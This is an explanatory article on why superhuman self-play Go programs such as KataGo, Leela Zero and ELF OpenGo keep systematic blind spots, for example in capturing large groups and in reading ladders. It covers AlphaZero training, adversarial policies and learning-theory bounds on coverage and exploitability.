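# Systematic blind spots in superhuman self-play game agents

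## Go, self-play training and scoring by the rules

A self-play game agent is a computer program that learns a board game by playing against itself. It starts with random moves and no human games to copy, and the rules determine who won each game. Such agents play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person, but some of them also lose to very weak opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the best professionals, mostly by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo had wrongly treated as safe. Amateurs beat the program that was trained to defeat KataGo. A blind spot is a recognisable class of positions that an otherwise very strong agent consistently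 misjudges. KataGo still had this one even though it had trained on tens of millions of games scored by the exact rules of Go.

### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game and so has 361 points. Stones never move, and in practice they leave the board only when the opponent captures them. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins.

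Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along a line (diagonals do not count) form a connected group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group, whatever its size, and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

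Most of the skill lies in seeing, long before the last liberty goes, which groups will survive. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group surrounds. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties outside it and then play into the eye as the capturing move. Two separate eyes defeat this plan, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played into either of them alone has no liberties of its own. A group with two eyes is therefore alive for good. A group that cannot make two eyes, and cannot connect to a living group or capture its way out, is dead, even though its stones may still be standing on the board. (There are exceptions. In a seki, two opposing groups without two eyes survive side by side because whichever player attacks first loses stones.)

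The ko rule prevents endless repetition. Sometimes a player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately take the capturing stone back, which would restore the earlier position. Players call this shape a ko, and the rule forbids the immediate recapture. The opponent usually makes a threat elsewhere, waits for the other player to answer it, and then recaptures legally, since the board as a whole has changed. The life of a group in one corner can therefore depend on threats in another. Superko, the general form of the rule, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

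Human players usually stop once they agree on what the score would be if they played on, as notes from the University of Alberta explain, and this requires them to agree which groups are dead. Training programs need rules that don't depend on such agreement, and they usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in ten sentences on Tromp's page *The game of Go*. The game ends after two consecutive passes. The rules use area scoring, in which each player gets one point for every stone of her colour on the board and one for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to her colour. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. White also receives a fixed bonus for moving second, called komi, which is agreed beforehand and often includes a half point to rule out ties.

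A computer can work out the Tromp-Taylor score from the final grid with a few lines of code, without judging whether any group is dead. However, the players may need extra moves at the end of the game. Suppose a hopeless white stone stands inside a large black area. Two people would agree to remove it. Under Tromp-Taylor rules without such an agreement, the stone scores a point for White, and the empty area around it touches both colours and scores nothing for Black, so Black has to capture the stone before passing. KataGo trains with slightly relaxed rules, which do not require a player to capture stray enemy stones inside territory enclosed by pass-alive groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, and an algorithm can prove this.

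### One cycle of AlphaZero training

The recipe that nearly all strong self-play Go programs follow comes from the company DeepMind, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it its general form under the name AlphaZero. At its centre is a neural network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all of the network's adjustable numbers. The network takes in a board position $s$ and has two outputs:

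$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy head produces $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities for the next move (in Go, one for each of the 361 points and one for the pass). The value head produces $v$, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game for the player to move. AlphaZero's input for Go consists only of the positions of both players' stones over the last eight turns and the colour to play, so the network has to learn to recognise groups, liberties and eyes.

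The network does not choose moves on its own during training. It guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search begins at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position on the way it picks the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives a version that comes to this in simpler notation:

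$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $a$ is one of the available moves. $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has examined beyond $a$, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy head gives to $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has gone through $a$, and $N$ is the sum of these counts over all available moves. The constant $k$, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of the second term. That term gives a bonus to moves that have a high $P(a)$ and that the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as $n(a)$ grows, so the choice of move eventually depends on $Q(a)$.

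When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, has the network evaluate it once, and uses that value to update the average for every move on the path to it. If the position ends the game, the program uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

The policy head strongly influences which moves the search tries. If it gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the search has not tried that move after 100 steps, the move's bonus is 1.1 × 0.001 × √100, or 0.011, on a scale where a certain loss and a certain win are 2 apart. If the move is still untried after 10,000 steps, the bonus is 0.11. When another move looks clearly good in the meantime, the search may not try the neglected move for thousands of steps, however strong it is.

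AlphaZero runs 800 of these steps for every move of its training games. The share of steps that pass through each candidate move at the current position, the root of the search, forms a new probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It plays both sides this way. To vary the games, it also mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities at the root, which sometimes leads the search to a move it would otherwise have ignored.

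When a game is over, the program scores the final position by the rules and gets the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then stores the positions of the game, each with the distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the search produced there and with $z$ as seen by the player to move. All positions from one game thus carry the same result, with the sign switching from turn to turn. The next step is to adjust $\theta$ on batches of stored positions so as to reduce the loss

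$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ fits the value head to the results. If the network predicted 0.9 for a player, the term is 0.01 if that player won and 3.61 if that player lost. The middle term, a cross-entropy, multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the matching policy-head probability and sums the products. With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so it fits the policy head to the search. The last term discourages large values in $\theta$, and the constant $c$ controls how strongly.

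The cycle then repeats with the updated network. Search guided by a network usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better guesses. For Go, Silver and colleagues trained the network on 21 million games in 34 hours, over 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate the games.

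The value head learns from game outcomes, which the rules determine, while the policy head learns from the search, which depends on both heads' current outputs at nearly every step.

### The programs

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, learned partly from human games and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo Zero, released the following year, learned without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), its three-day run consisted of 4.9 million self-play games at 1,600 search steps a move, with Tromp-Taylor scoring throughout. AlphaZero simplified the method, extended it to chess and shogi, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against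 the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind did not release these programs, so most of what outsiders know about blind spots comes from open copies. Leela Zero is an open-source version of the same approach. Volunteers donated the computing time for it, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks and won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo, which David Wu began at the trading firm Jane Street, reached ELF OpenGo's strength with roughly a fiftieth of the computation and later became a standard analysis tool for Go players.

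The computing used for such training is usually measured in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one day on one Nvidia V100 chip. KataGo's first published run took about 500. Most of the later attacks targeted a KataGo network from June 2022, which Wang and colleagues call Latest. They estimate that its training took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days and 56.6 million self-play games.

### What KataGo adds

KataGo keeps the AlphaZero cycle but tries to learn more from each game. Wu reasons that the result of a game gives the value head very little information, a single noisy win or loss after hundreds of moves. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which corner was at fault. KataGo's network therefore also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end and by how much the winner will win. The training process can read these extra prediction targets,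 called auxiliary targets, off the finished game, and they help locate the error. In shorter runs that left out one component at a time, removing the ownership and score targets slowed learning by a factor of about 1.65. Removing another auxiliary target, the opponent's next reply, slowed it by a factor of about 1.3.

Wu also gave the network some Go knowledge that AlphaZero has to discover for itself. The input marks stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, areas that are pass-alive, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a forced zigzag chase across the board. Without these hand-made features and a couple of small shortcuts for ending the game, learning was slower by a factor of about 1.55. Because the June 2022 network's input already included the number of liberties for a group close to capture, its failures with large groups are harder to explain as simple miscounting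 at the last moment.

KataGo also adds global pooling, which spreads information across the board faster. Each layer of a network like AlphaZero's combines each point with its immediate neighbours, so information travels only a short distance per layer. At a few places in its network, KataGo takes averages and maxima over the entire board and feeds them back to every point.

KataGo's training games are more varied than AlphaZero's too. Komi, board size (from 9×9 to 19×19) and several details of the rules change at random from game to game. About 5% of games give Black free extra moves at the start, another 5% begin with highly unusual openings, and in 2.5% of positions the program branches off to try an alternative move, so that the network learns to answer moves that a full search might never play. Wu did this mainly to make KataGo useful for reviewing amateur games, which are full of positions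 that two strong players would not reach. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo let a side resign during training when the program judged its position hopeless. KataGo plays its games to the end, so their results come from the finished board rather than from the program's own estimate of who is winning.

### Visits, and what "superhuman" means

A visit (also called a playout or simulation) is one step of the search described above, and a program's look-ahead is usually measured in visits per move. At one visit there is no look-ahead, and the policy head alone picks the move. Depending on the visit count, the same network can play like a mediocre professional or far better than any human, so a claim to have beaten KataGo means little without that number.

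KataGo passed professional level early in training, according to Wu's own figures for play at 1,600 visits. The best of its smallest networks played like a strong amateur after less than a day of training. The next size up reached the level of a strong professional within two days, and the two largest sizes were superhuman.

Wang and colleagues estimated the June 2022 network's strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games out of eleven. They had no matches between that network and top professionals, so they compared the two indirectly. They assumed that ELF OpenGo, at the 80,000 visits per move it used for its 20 wins, would beat the best human at least nine times in ten. They then estimated the rating differences between ELF OpenGo and an early KataGo network, and between that network and the June 2022 one, using matches between programs and the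 measured rating gain from extra visits.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 KataGo network | 1 | about 2,740 (weak professional) |
| June 2022 KataGo network | 8 | about 3,060 (world top 500) |
| Best human at the time | – | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early version | 80,000 | at least 4,245 (assumed) |
| June 2022 KataGo network | 512 | about 4,500 |

By these numbers, KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks at up to 10 million visits, and at that maximum a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

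The estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues point out that twenty wins out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true winning rate of only 83%. They are also not quite consistent about the strength of KataGo without search. Elsewhere in the same paper they call it competitive with top professionals, but a separate comparison, based on the rankings of KataGo bots on an online Go server, puts it near the hundred best players in Europe. At 4,096 visits, however, KataGo's lead over humans is so large that an error of several hundred points would not erase it.

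A more basic assumption in the chain is that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they cannot represent any other pattern. The assumption seems to hold well enough among professionals and ordinary strong programs. It fails for the program that Wang and colleagues trained, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and so would need a rating both above KataGo's and below an amateur's. "Superhuman" therefore describes a program's results against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

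## Why exact results leave rarely visited positions uncorrected

Opponents trying to play good Go, including copies of the program itself, rarely steer the game into positions that a program like KataGo misjudges, so self-play produces few examples of them. When such a position comes up, the result depends on whether either side noticed what was at stake, so a game can be scored correctly and its result can still be misleading about the position. Where there are no examples, the network has to extrapolate from other kinds of positions. A blind spot can therefore persist through tens of millions of correctly scored games, though this doesn't prove that any particular program has one.

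### The value loss is an average

The value head's part of the training loss is the average squared gap $(z-v)^2$ over the stored positions. Let $d(s)$ be the share of those positions that are $s$. The average is then

$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z - v(s))^2 \mid s\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the games that passed through $s$. Now take a class of positions $B$, such as all positions with a certain kind of endangered group, and let $d(B)$ be its total share. The loss splits into two parts:

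$$L = (1-d(B))\,L_{\text{rest}} + d(B)\,L_B$$

Since $z$ and $v$ both lie between −1 and 1, the squared gap between them cannot exceed 4. The class therefore adds at most $4\,d(B)$ to the loss, however badly the network misjudges it. The same factor $d(B)$ scales down the class's part of the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the network's weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern occurs in 1 of 100,000 games and is on the board for 20 of the 200 positions in such a game. Positions with the pattern then make up one millionth of the data. On AlphaZero's schedule of 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, about 2,900 of the 2.9 billion positions drawn would contain it. One would appear about every 244 steps, in a batch with 4,095 others that change the same weights for other reasons. If the network were as wrong as possible about all 2,900, the average loss would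 rise by four millionths.

Rarity alone slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, because even a tiny contribution is not zero. A network with spare capacity can fit rare examples if no other data pushes its predictions in the opposite direction, and 2,900 consistent examples might well be enough.

The share $d(B)$ also depends on the program's own play. If both sides treat a pattern as harmless, neither has a reason to aim for it. If the program later learns that the pattern is dangerous, the side in danger will avoid it, and examples become scarce again. The random noise in AlphaZero's search and KataGo's unusual openings widen the range of positions, but they work best for patterns that are one or two odd moves away from normal play. If a pattern needs ten odd moves by the same player, and the program picks each with a probability of one in ten, the whole sequence has a probability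 of one in ten billion. Restart methods change the shares directly by starting games from selected positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods with a loss that weights each position by the probability that a game starts there.

### An exact result is not the value under perfect play

Every Go position $s$ has a value under perfect play, $v^*(s)$, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake. It also has an average result under the current program's play, $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, where $z$ is the result of a game. The prediction that minimises the squared loss at $s$ is $v^\pi(s)$. Exact scoring makes $z$ correct for the game the program played, but it does not bring $v^\pi$ closer to $v^*$.

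The invented pattern can serve again. Suppose it consists of a large group that the attacker can capture with correct play, that the capture decides the game, and that the defender wins otherwise. The program, playing the attacker, finds the capture 5% of the time. In 10 million games the pattern occurs 100 times. The attacker captures the group in about 5 of these games and misses the chance in about 95, so the average label from the defender's side is

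$$0.95 \times (+1) + 0.05 \times (-1) = +0.90$$

The position is lost under perfect play, so its true value is −1. All 100 results are correct, but the value head that fits them best outputs +0.90, which rates the position as nearly won. If the network output −1, its average loss on these games would be 3.8, because the squared error is 4 in each of the 95 games that were won. At +0.90 the average loss is 0.19, so training would push a correct evaluation towards the wrong one.

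| How often the attacker finds the capture | Average label for the defender | Loss if the network outputs the average label | Loss if it outputs the true value, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 5% | +0.90 | 0.19 | 3.80 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 95% | −0.90 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The average label turns negative only when the attacker finds the capture more than half the time. Since the 20 stored positions from each game share one result, the sample is effectively 100 games. If training uses only the latest million games, about ten contain the pattern, and the chance that none of those ten contains a capture is 0.95^10, or about 60%. KataGo's ownership target has the same limitation, because unless the attacker captures the group, the defender owns those points at the end of the game.

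Self-play usually corrects this problem. Once the program occasionally finds a capture, training on the search results makes the policy head give the capturing moves more probability. The attacker then finds the capture more often, and the labels for the defender's positions fall. Wang and colleagues therefore expect self-play to have already found the easy exploits and made the program immune to them. But this correction can start only if the search favours the capturing moves. For that, the search must read far enough to reach the capture, or the value head must already rate the positions along the way as bad for the defender. In a blind spot the value head does not rate them as bad, and the policy head may give the moves so little probability that the search rarely examines them.

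One known remedy is to evaluate a strategy against the best possible reply instead of against a copy of itself. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) analyses algorithms that do this. (A zero-sum Markov game is one in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the future depends only on the current position and the players' moves.) The evaluation step holds one player's strategy fixed and solves for the opponent's best counter-strategy over a chosen number of moves. In the example, this gives −1 once that number is large enough to reach the capture, even if the program itself would find the capture only 5% of the time. The drawback is the extra computation, since every round of training now includes a separate optimisation problem for the opponent. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum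 Markov Games* (2023) criticises the method as inefficient for this reason. AlphaZero avoids the extra computation by letting the current network play both sides.

### Positions that the data do not settle

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. The 56.6 million games used to train the June 2022 KataGo network contain perhaps ten billion, so nearly every middle-game position KataGo faces is new to it, yet it plays most of them extremely well. Training coverage therefore has to be judged by kinds of positions rather than individual positions, but it is hard to know which positions the network treats as the same kind.

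Suppose that almost every large group with many liberties survived in the training games. A network that rates all such groups as safe fits these games with the same loss as one that makes an exception for a shape that never occurred in them. The network's design and what it learned elsewhere therefore determine which of the two results from training.

Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, gave conditions under which this extrapolation is safe. Their method, modelled on AlphaGo Zero, uses search to improve the estimates at the positions it visits, then fits a model to the improved estimates. They prove that the largest expected error over all positions shrinks by a constant factor per round if the search returns better estimates than the current model and the visited positions include a representative set. A set is representative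 if a model fitted to it has errors elsewhere of at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the training data.

To show that an algorithm can meet these conditions, Shah and colleagues choose positions by random sampling and use a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts from the most similar stored positions. For a game whose positions form a continuous space of dimension $m$, their algorithm takes about $\delta^{-(m+4)}$ steps to reach an error of $\delta$, and no method can guarantee that error in fewer than about $\delta^{-(m+2)}$. With ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies the number of steps their algorithm needs by $2^{14}$, or about 16,000. With one dimension for each of the 361 points of a Go board, the factor would be $2^{365}$, a number of 110 digits. These figures do not apply to KataGo, because Go positions do not form a continuous space and a neural network can use regularities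 that a nearest-neighbour rule misses. The proof does show how much the result depends on which positions are chosen. Random sampling eventually reaches every region of the space, whereas self-play returns to the regions where its own moves lead. AlphaZero also trains its value head on game results instead of the search's improved estimates, and it searches with a fixed budget of 800 steps, while the theorem allows as much search as the required accuracy needs.

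A small experiment with Connect Four also gives weak evidence for the coverage argument. Players of this game drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and a program can compute perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on it and compared their moves with those of a perfect solver. The agents matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in their own games, but on only 58.9% (33 of 56) in positions that came from random legal moves. The sample is so small that the second figure could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction, and random positions may simply be harder. Even good coverage would not be enough in every game, because the network must also be able to learn the rule that decides who wins. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work on Nim, a game of removing counters from heaps, where learning that rule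 seems to be the obstacle.

### From average error to exploitability

Learning theory has a quantity that relates a small average error to a guarantee against every opponent. It comes from the study of approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current strategy and switching to the moves that look best under that estimate. Older results bounded the final loss in terms of the largest error at any position. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) argued that such bounds have little practical use because most learning methods minimise an average squared error, so he derived bounds in terms of average errors.

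Such bounds need an assumption about the data. Jamieson gives a simple version in lecture slides for a University of Washington course. It requires a constant $C$ such that for every strategy $\pi$, every stage $h$ of the game, every position $s$ and every move $a$,

$$\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\nu_h(s,a)} \le C$$

The numerator is the probability that play under $\pi$ reaches $s$ at stage $h$ and continues with $a$. The denominator is the fraction of the data for stage $h$ that consists of that position and move. The smallest such $C$, called a concentrability coefficient, measures how much more often some strategy could reach a position than that position appears in the training data.

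Perolat and colleagues carried the analysis over to two-player games. They bound $v^* - v_\mu$, where $v_\mu$ is what strategy $\mu$ achieves against an opponent who plays the best counter-strategy. This difference is the exploitability of $\mu$, the amount that a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game. With root-mean-square errors, and without a term that fades as the rounds go on, their bound amounts to

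$$\lVert v^* - v_\mu \rVert_{\rho} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(2\gamma\, e + e'\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of positions over which we measure exploitability. The largest evaluation error in any round, averaged over the training distribution, is $e$, and $e'$ is the corresponding error in choosing the best moves. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Go has no discounting, but Perolat and colleagues note that similar bounds hold for games that end quickly enough whatever the players do. The coefficient $C$ now covers every pair of strategies, one for each player, and it is infinite if any pair can reach a position missing from the data.

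In the invented example, the pattern makes up one millionth of the self-play positions. Against an attacker who creates it in every game, it makes up 20 positions in 200, a share 100,000 times as large. If the network outputs +0.90 where −1 is correct, its squared error there is 3.61. Even if it is perfect everywhere else, its mean squared error is 0.0000036 in self-play and 0.361 against that attacker.

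For Go, the coefficient is infinite with any data set that could be collected. The players' moves fully determine how the board changes, so some pair of strategies leads with certainty to any given legal position, and no data set holds more than a tiny fraction of those positions. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for KataGo. It doesn't imply that KataGo will fail either, since it only limits how badly an agent can do. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest ratio with the expected squared ratio, which is never larger and often much smaller. Still, some dependence of this kind seems unavoidable. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) cites an example where dependence on the coefficient is necessary, from work on learning by gradually adjusting the strategy. It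 also repeats an earlier observation that assuming a small coefficient amounts to restricting how the game can develop.

### One missing reply

A learner may not need data on every pair of strategies to be guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied the minimum data needed when the learner has only a fixed set of recorded play. Data on the optimal strategy alone can be enough with a single player, but data on equilibrium play alone are not enough with two. The data must also include what happens when either player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays any other strategy, a condition Cui and Du call unilateral concentration.

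The proof uses two tiny games. The first player chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the second chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$. The table gives the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to minimize.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The data contain every combination except $a_2$ with $b_1$, the only one in which the games differ. In game 1 the equilibrium is $a_1$ and $b_1$, and in game 2 it is $a_2$ and $b_2$. Both pairs are in the data, but no algorithm can determine from the data which game produced them, however many records it has. Its output will be exploitable by a fixed amount in at least one of the games.

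Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns, and in that form it closely resembles the overlooked capture in Go. The first player plays $a_2$. In game 1 the reply $b_1$ refutes this move completely, but that reply never appears in the data. The second player always answers $b_2$ there, which gives 0.75, so $a_2$ looks excellent.

Covering one-sided deviations takes far less data than covering everything, but still an enormous amount. If each player has ten choices at each of ten turns, there are $10^{20}$ possible games. About $2 \times 10^{10}$ of them arise when one side keeps to a fixed equilibrium strategy and the other plays anything. In Go these deviations include long sequences of moves that any decent player would reject, and self-play between two copies of a strong program almost never produces them. For games with alternating turns, Cui and Du's algorithm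 has a guaranteed gap to equilibrium of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S H^3}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of positions, $H$ is the length of the game, $n$ is the number of recorded games, and $C^*$ is a concentrability coefficient that considers only one-sided deviations. If the data contain the crucial deviation a hundred times less often, and $C^*$ rises a hundredfold as a result, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many games.

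Cui and Du's setting differs from self-play in three ways. Their learner cannot collect more data, whereas a self-play program keeps generating new games and could in principle try $b_1$ in one of them. Their analysis also treats every position separately, whereas a neural network carries over what it learns in one position to others, which can help or hurt. The most important difference is that their learner is not given the rules of the game. A Go program has the rules, and in the tiny example a two-move search would reveal the payoff of $b_1$. The theorem therefore implies that the recorded games cannot rule out a refutation they do not contain, not that self-play must fail in Go. Search or generalisation has to supply the missing information, and search may fail to do so when the refutation takes dozens of moves and the policy head gives its first move a tiny probability.

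Their algorithm also has a safeguard that AlphaZero lacks. It subtracts a penalty from its estimate for each position-move pair, and the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times that pair appears in the data. AlphaZero's value head outputs only a single number, so the search treats a +0.90 based on a million similar games the same as a +0.90 that the network extrapolated.

### Fictitious play

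There are good reasons to expect self-play to correct such weaknesses. Both sides try to win, so any weakness that one side can find makes the other side lose games, and training then works to remove it. Wang and colleagues compare this to training image classifiers on images designed to mislead them, which takes a lot of computation but makes the classifiers somewhat more robust. The case is stronger for idealised versions of self-play, which provably converge to a Nash equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, as Wang and colleagues note, citing Brown (1951) and Heinrich and colleagues (2015).

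The classic idealised version is fictitious play, in which each player in every round plays the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player answers only the opponent's latest move, play cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If each answers the average instead, individual choices still cycle, but the long-run frequency of each move approaches one third, and a player who mixes the moves in those proportions cannot lose on average. To apply the idea to Go, one treats each complete plan for playing the game as a single move in a much larger version of rock-paper-scissors.

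An equilibrium strategy can misjudge positions that its own moves always avoid, as long as it is right in the positions that an opponent can force on it. If AlphaZero-style training really carried out fictitious play for long enough, the only remaining blind spots would be in positions that no opponent could reach from the empty board.

Real training does not compute a best response. In the invented example, a best response to the program would play the capture every time, but the program that generates the training data plays it 5% of the time. Each update moves the network a small step towards the output of a limited search, which mostly examines moves the network itself proposed. The opponent is also the current network, not the average of all its predecessors, although some training schemes come closer to the ideal by keeping a population of older or specially trained opponents. The convergence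 proofs hold in the limit, for players that can represent any strategy exactly, which a network with a fixed number of weights cannot do. Tens of millions of games are also few compared with the number of complete plans for playing Go.

### Does Go become transitive at high skill?

In a game with many cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, as Wang and colleagues note, citing Balduzzi and colleagues (2019). They also report that Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argued that real-world games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Beginners' strategies may beat each other in circles, but among strong players, the better one beats nearly everybody. If so, cycles would matter less as a self-play program improved.

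The argument holds for a perfect player, who secures at least the value of the game against every opponent and so cannot be part of a cycle in which each player beats the next. But KataGo is not perfect, and its large lead over every human does not show how far it is from perfect play.

Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. They count it as evidence against the expectation that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and it is a clear counterexample to any claim that superhuman programs are free of such cycles. However, the adversary would rank near the bottom in a tournament of ordinary opponents, so strong players could still form an orderly ranking among themselves. Self-play offers little protection against this kind of cycle, because a strong program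 playing itself doesn't meet opponents that play Go so badly in general.

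## How Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misread ladders

Years before the attack on KataGo, self-play Go programs were known to misjudge ladders, the forced zigzag chases that Go players meet in their first weeks. Leela Zero had this blind spot, and so did ELF OpenGo, which won all its games against top professionals. Ladders are useful evidence because anyone can play one out on a board and see whether the stones escape, so a wrong evaluation can't be a deep idea that humans fail to follow.

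### A ladder, move by move

The diagram shows the lower left of a position from *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread by the amateur player xela. Columns are lettered, skipping I, as is usual in Go, and rows are numbered from the bottom. X is a black stone and O is a white one. On the board, odd numbers mark White's moves in the chase and even numbers mark Black's.

```
    C D E F G H J K
 8  . . . . . . . .
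 7  . . . . 7 . . .
 6  . . . 3 6 8 9 .
 5  X O O 2 4 5 . .
 4  X X O X 1 . . .
 3  . O X O . . . .
 2  . X X O . . . .
```

White 1 at G4 puts the black stone at F4 in atari, leaving F5 as its only liberty. Black 2 extends to F5, and the two black stones have two liberties, F6 and G5. White 3 fills F6, so Black has to extend to G5. The group again has two liberties, White fills one, and Black has to extend to the other. White has two possible ataris each time, and the wrong one lets Black escape with three liberties. Every two moves by each side shift the pattern one point up and one point to the right.

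On an empty board, the chase continues until Black reaches the edge and White captures the whole group. On xela's first test board, White has stones at P17 and R16, near the opposite corner. The ladder runs into them and White captures more than twenty stones. On the second test board, Black has stones at Q16 and R17 instead. The chase goes the same way for 41 moves, but Black's next move, at Q15, connects to the stone at Q16 and gives the group four liberties. White can no longer capture it, and the white stones along the path have so many gaps between them that Black can put two of them in atari at once. A stone like the one at Q16 is called a ladder breaker. Although it is twelve rows away from White's first move, it determines whether that move is very good or very bad.

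People can tell whether a ladder works without imagining 42 moves. They know how the pattern travels, so they follow the diagonal with their eyes and look for stones on it. Players in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread that MikeKyle started, mention a shortcut called the rule of six, under which only stones in a band six points wide along the path matter. When several stones in the band complicate the ladder, players still have to read out the moves. People also remember the result and check the ladder again only when a new stone is played near its path.

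### What makes ladders hard for the programs

Ladders are difficult partly because they are long. Facebook AI Research (2019) argued in a post about ELF OpenGo that Monte Carlo tree search handles long forced lines poorly because, even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of picking all of them is low. With 90% on each of 42 moves, the chance of following the whole line is about 1.2%. This calculation assumes that the search draws its moves at random from the policy head, but the search actually keeps returning to whichever move has the best score. In xela's tests, three of Leela Zero's smaller networks read a complete ladder with between 64 and 189 visits. The argument works better for a ladder that begins several moves into a variation, where the search may make only a few visits. The search also doesn't remember a ladder as a person would, so if the same ladder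 occurs in a hundred variations, it has to solve it a hundred times.

Distance also makes ladders hard to read. As in AlphaZero, each layer of Leela Zero's network combines only neighbouring points. The layers are paired in residual blocks, so information travels at most two points per block in any direction, and a stone at Q16 needs about six blocks to affect what the network computes at G4. Leela Zero's early networks had five or six. The output heads combine information from the whole board, but they are too simple to work out a ladder by themselves. Later networks had ten, fifteen and twenty blocks, more than enough to carry the information across the board, but three of them still missed the breaker at Q16, so a network must also learn to use that information during training.

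The training signal for ladders is weak for the reasons given in the previous section. An early version of this argument appears in *Leela Zero Stuck*, a thread that Uberdude opened in January 2018 after Leela Zero got into ladder trouble against a human. The player Bill Spight attributed the problem to "mutual blindness" between the two copies of the program. Another contributor, moha, objected that the losing side has a reason to try an unclear ladder, since it has little to lose and a roughly even chance of success. A third pointed out that early networks often played a ladder a third of the way across the board and then moved elsewhere. That ends badly whether or not the ladder worked, so the network learns little about the ladder breaker from the result.

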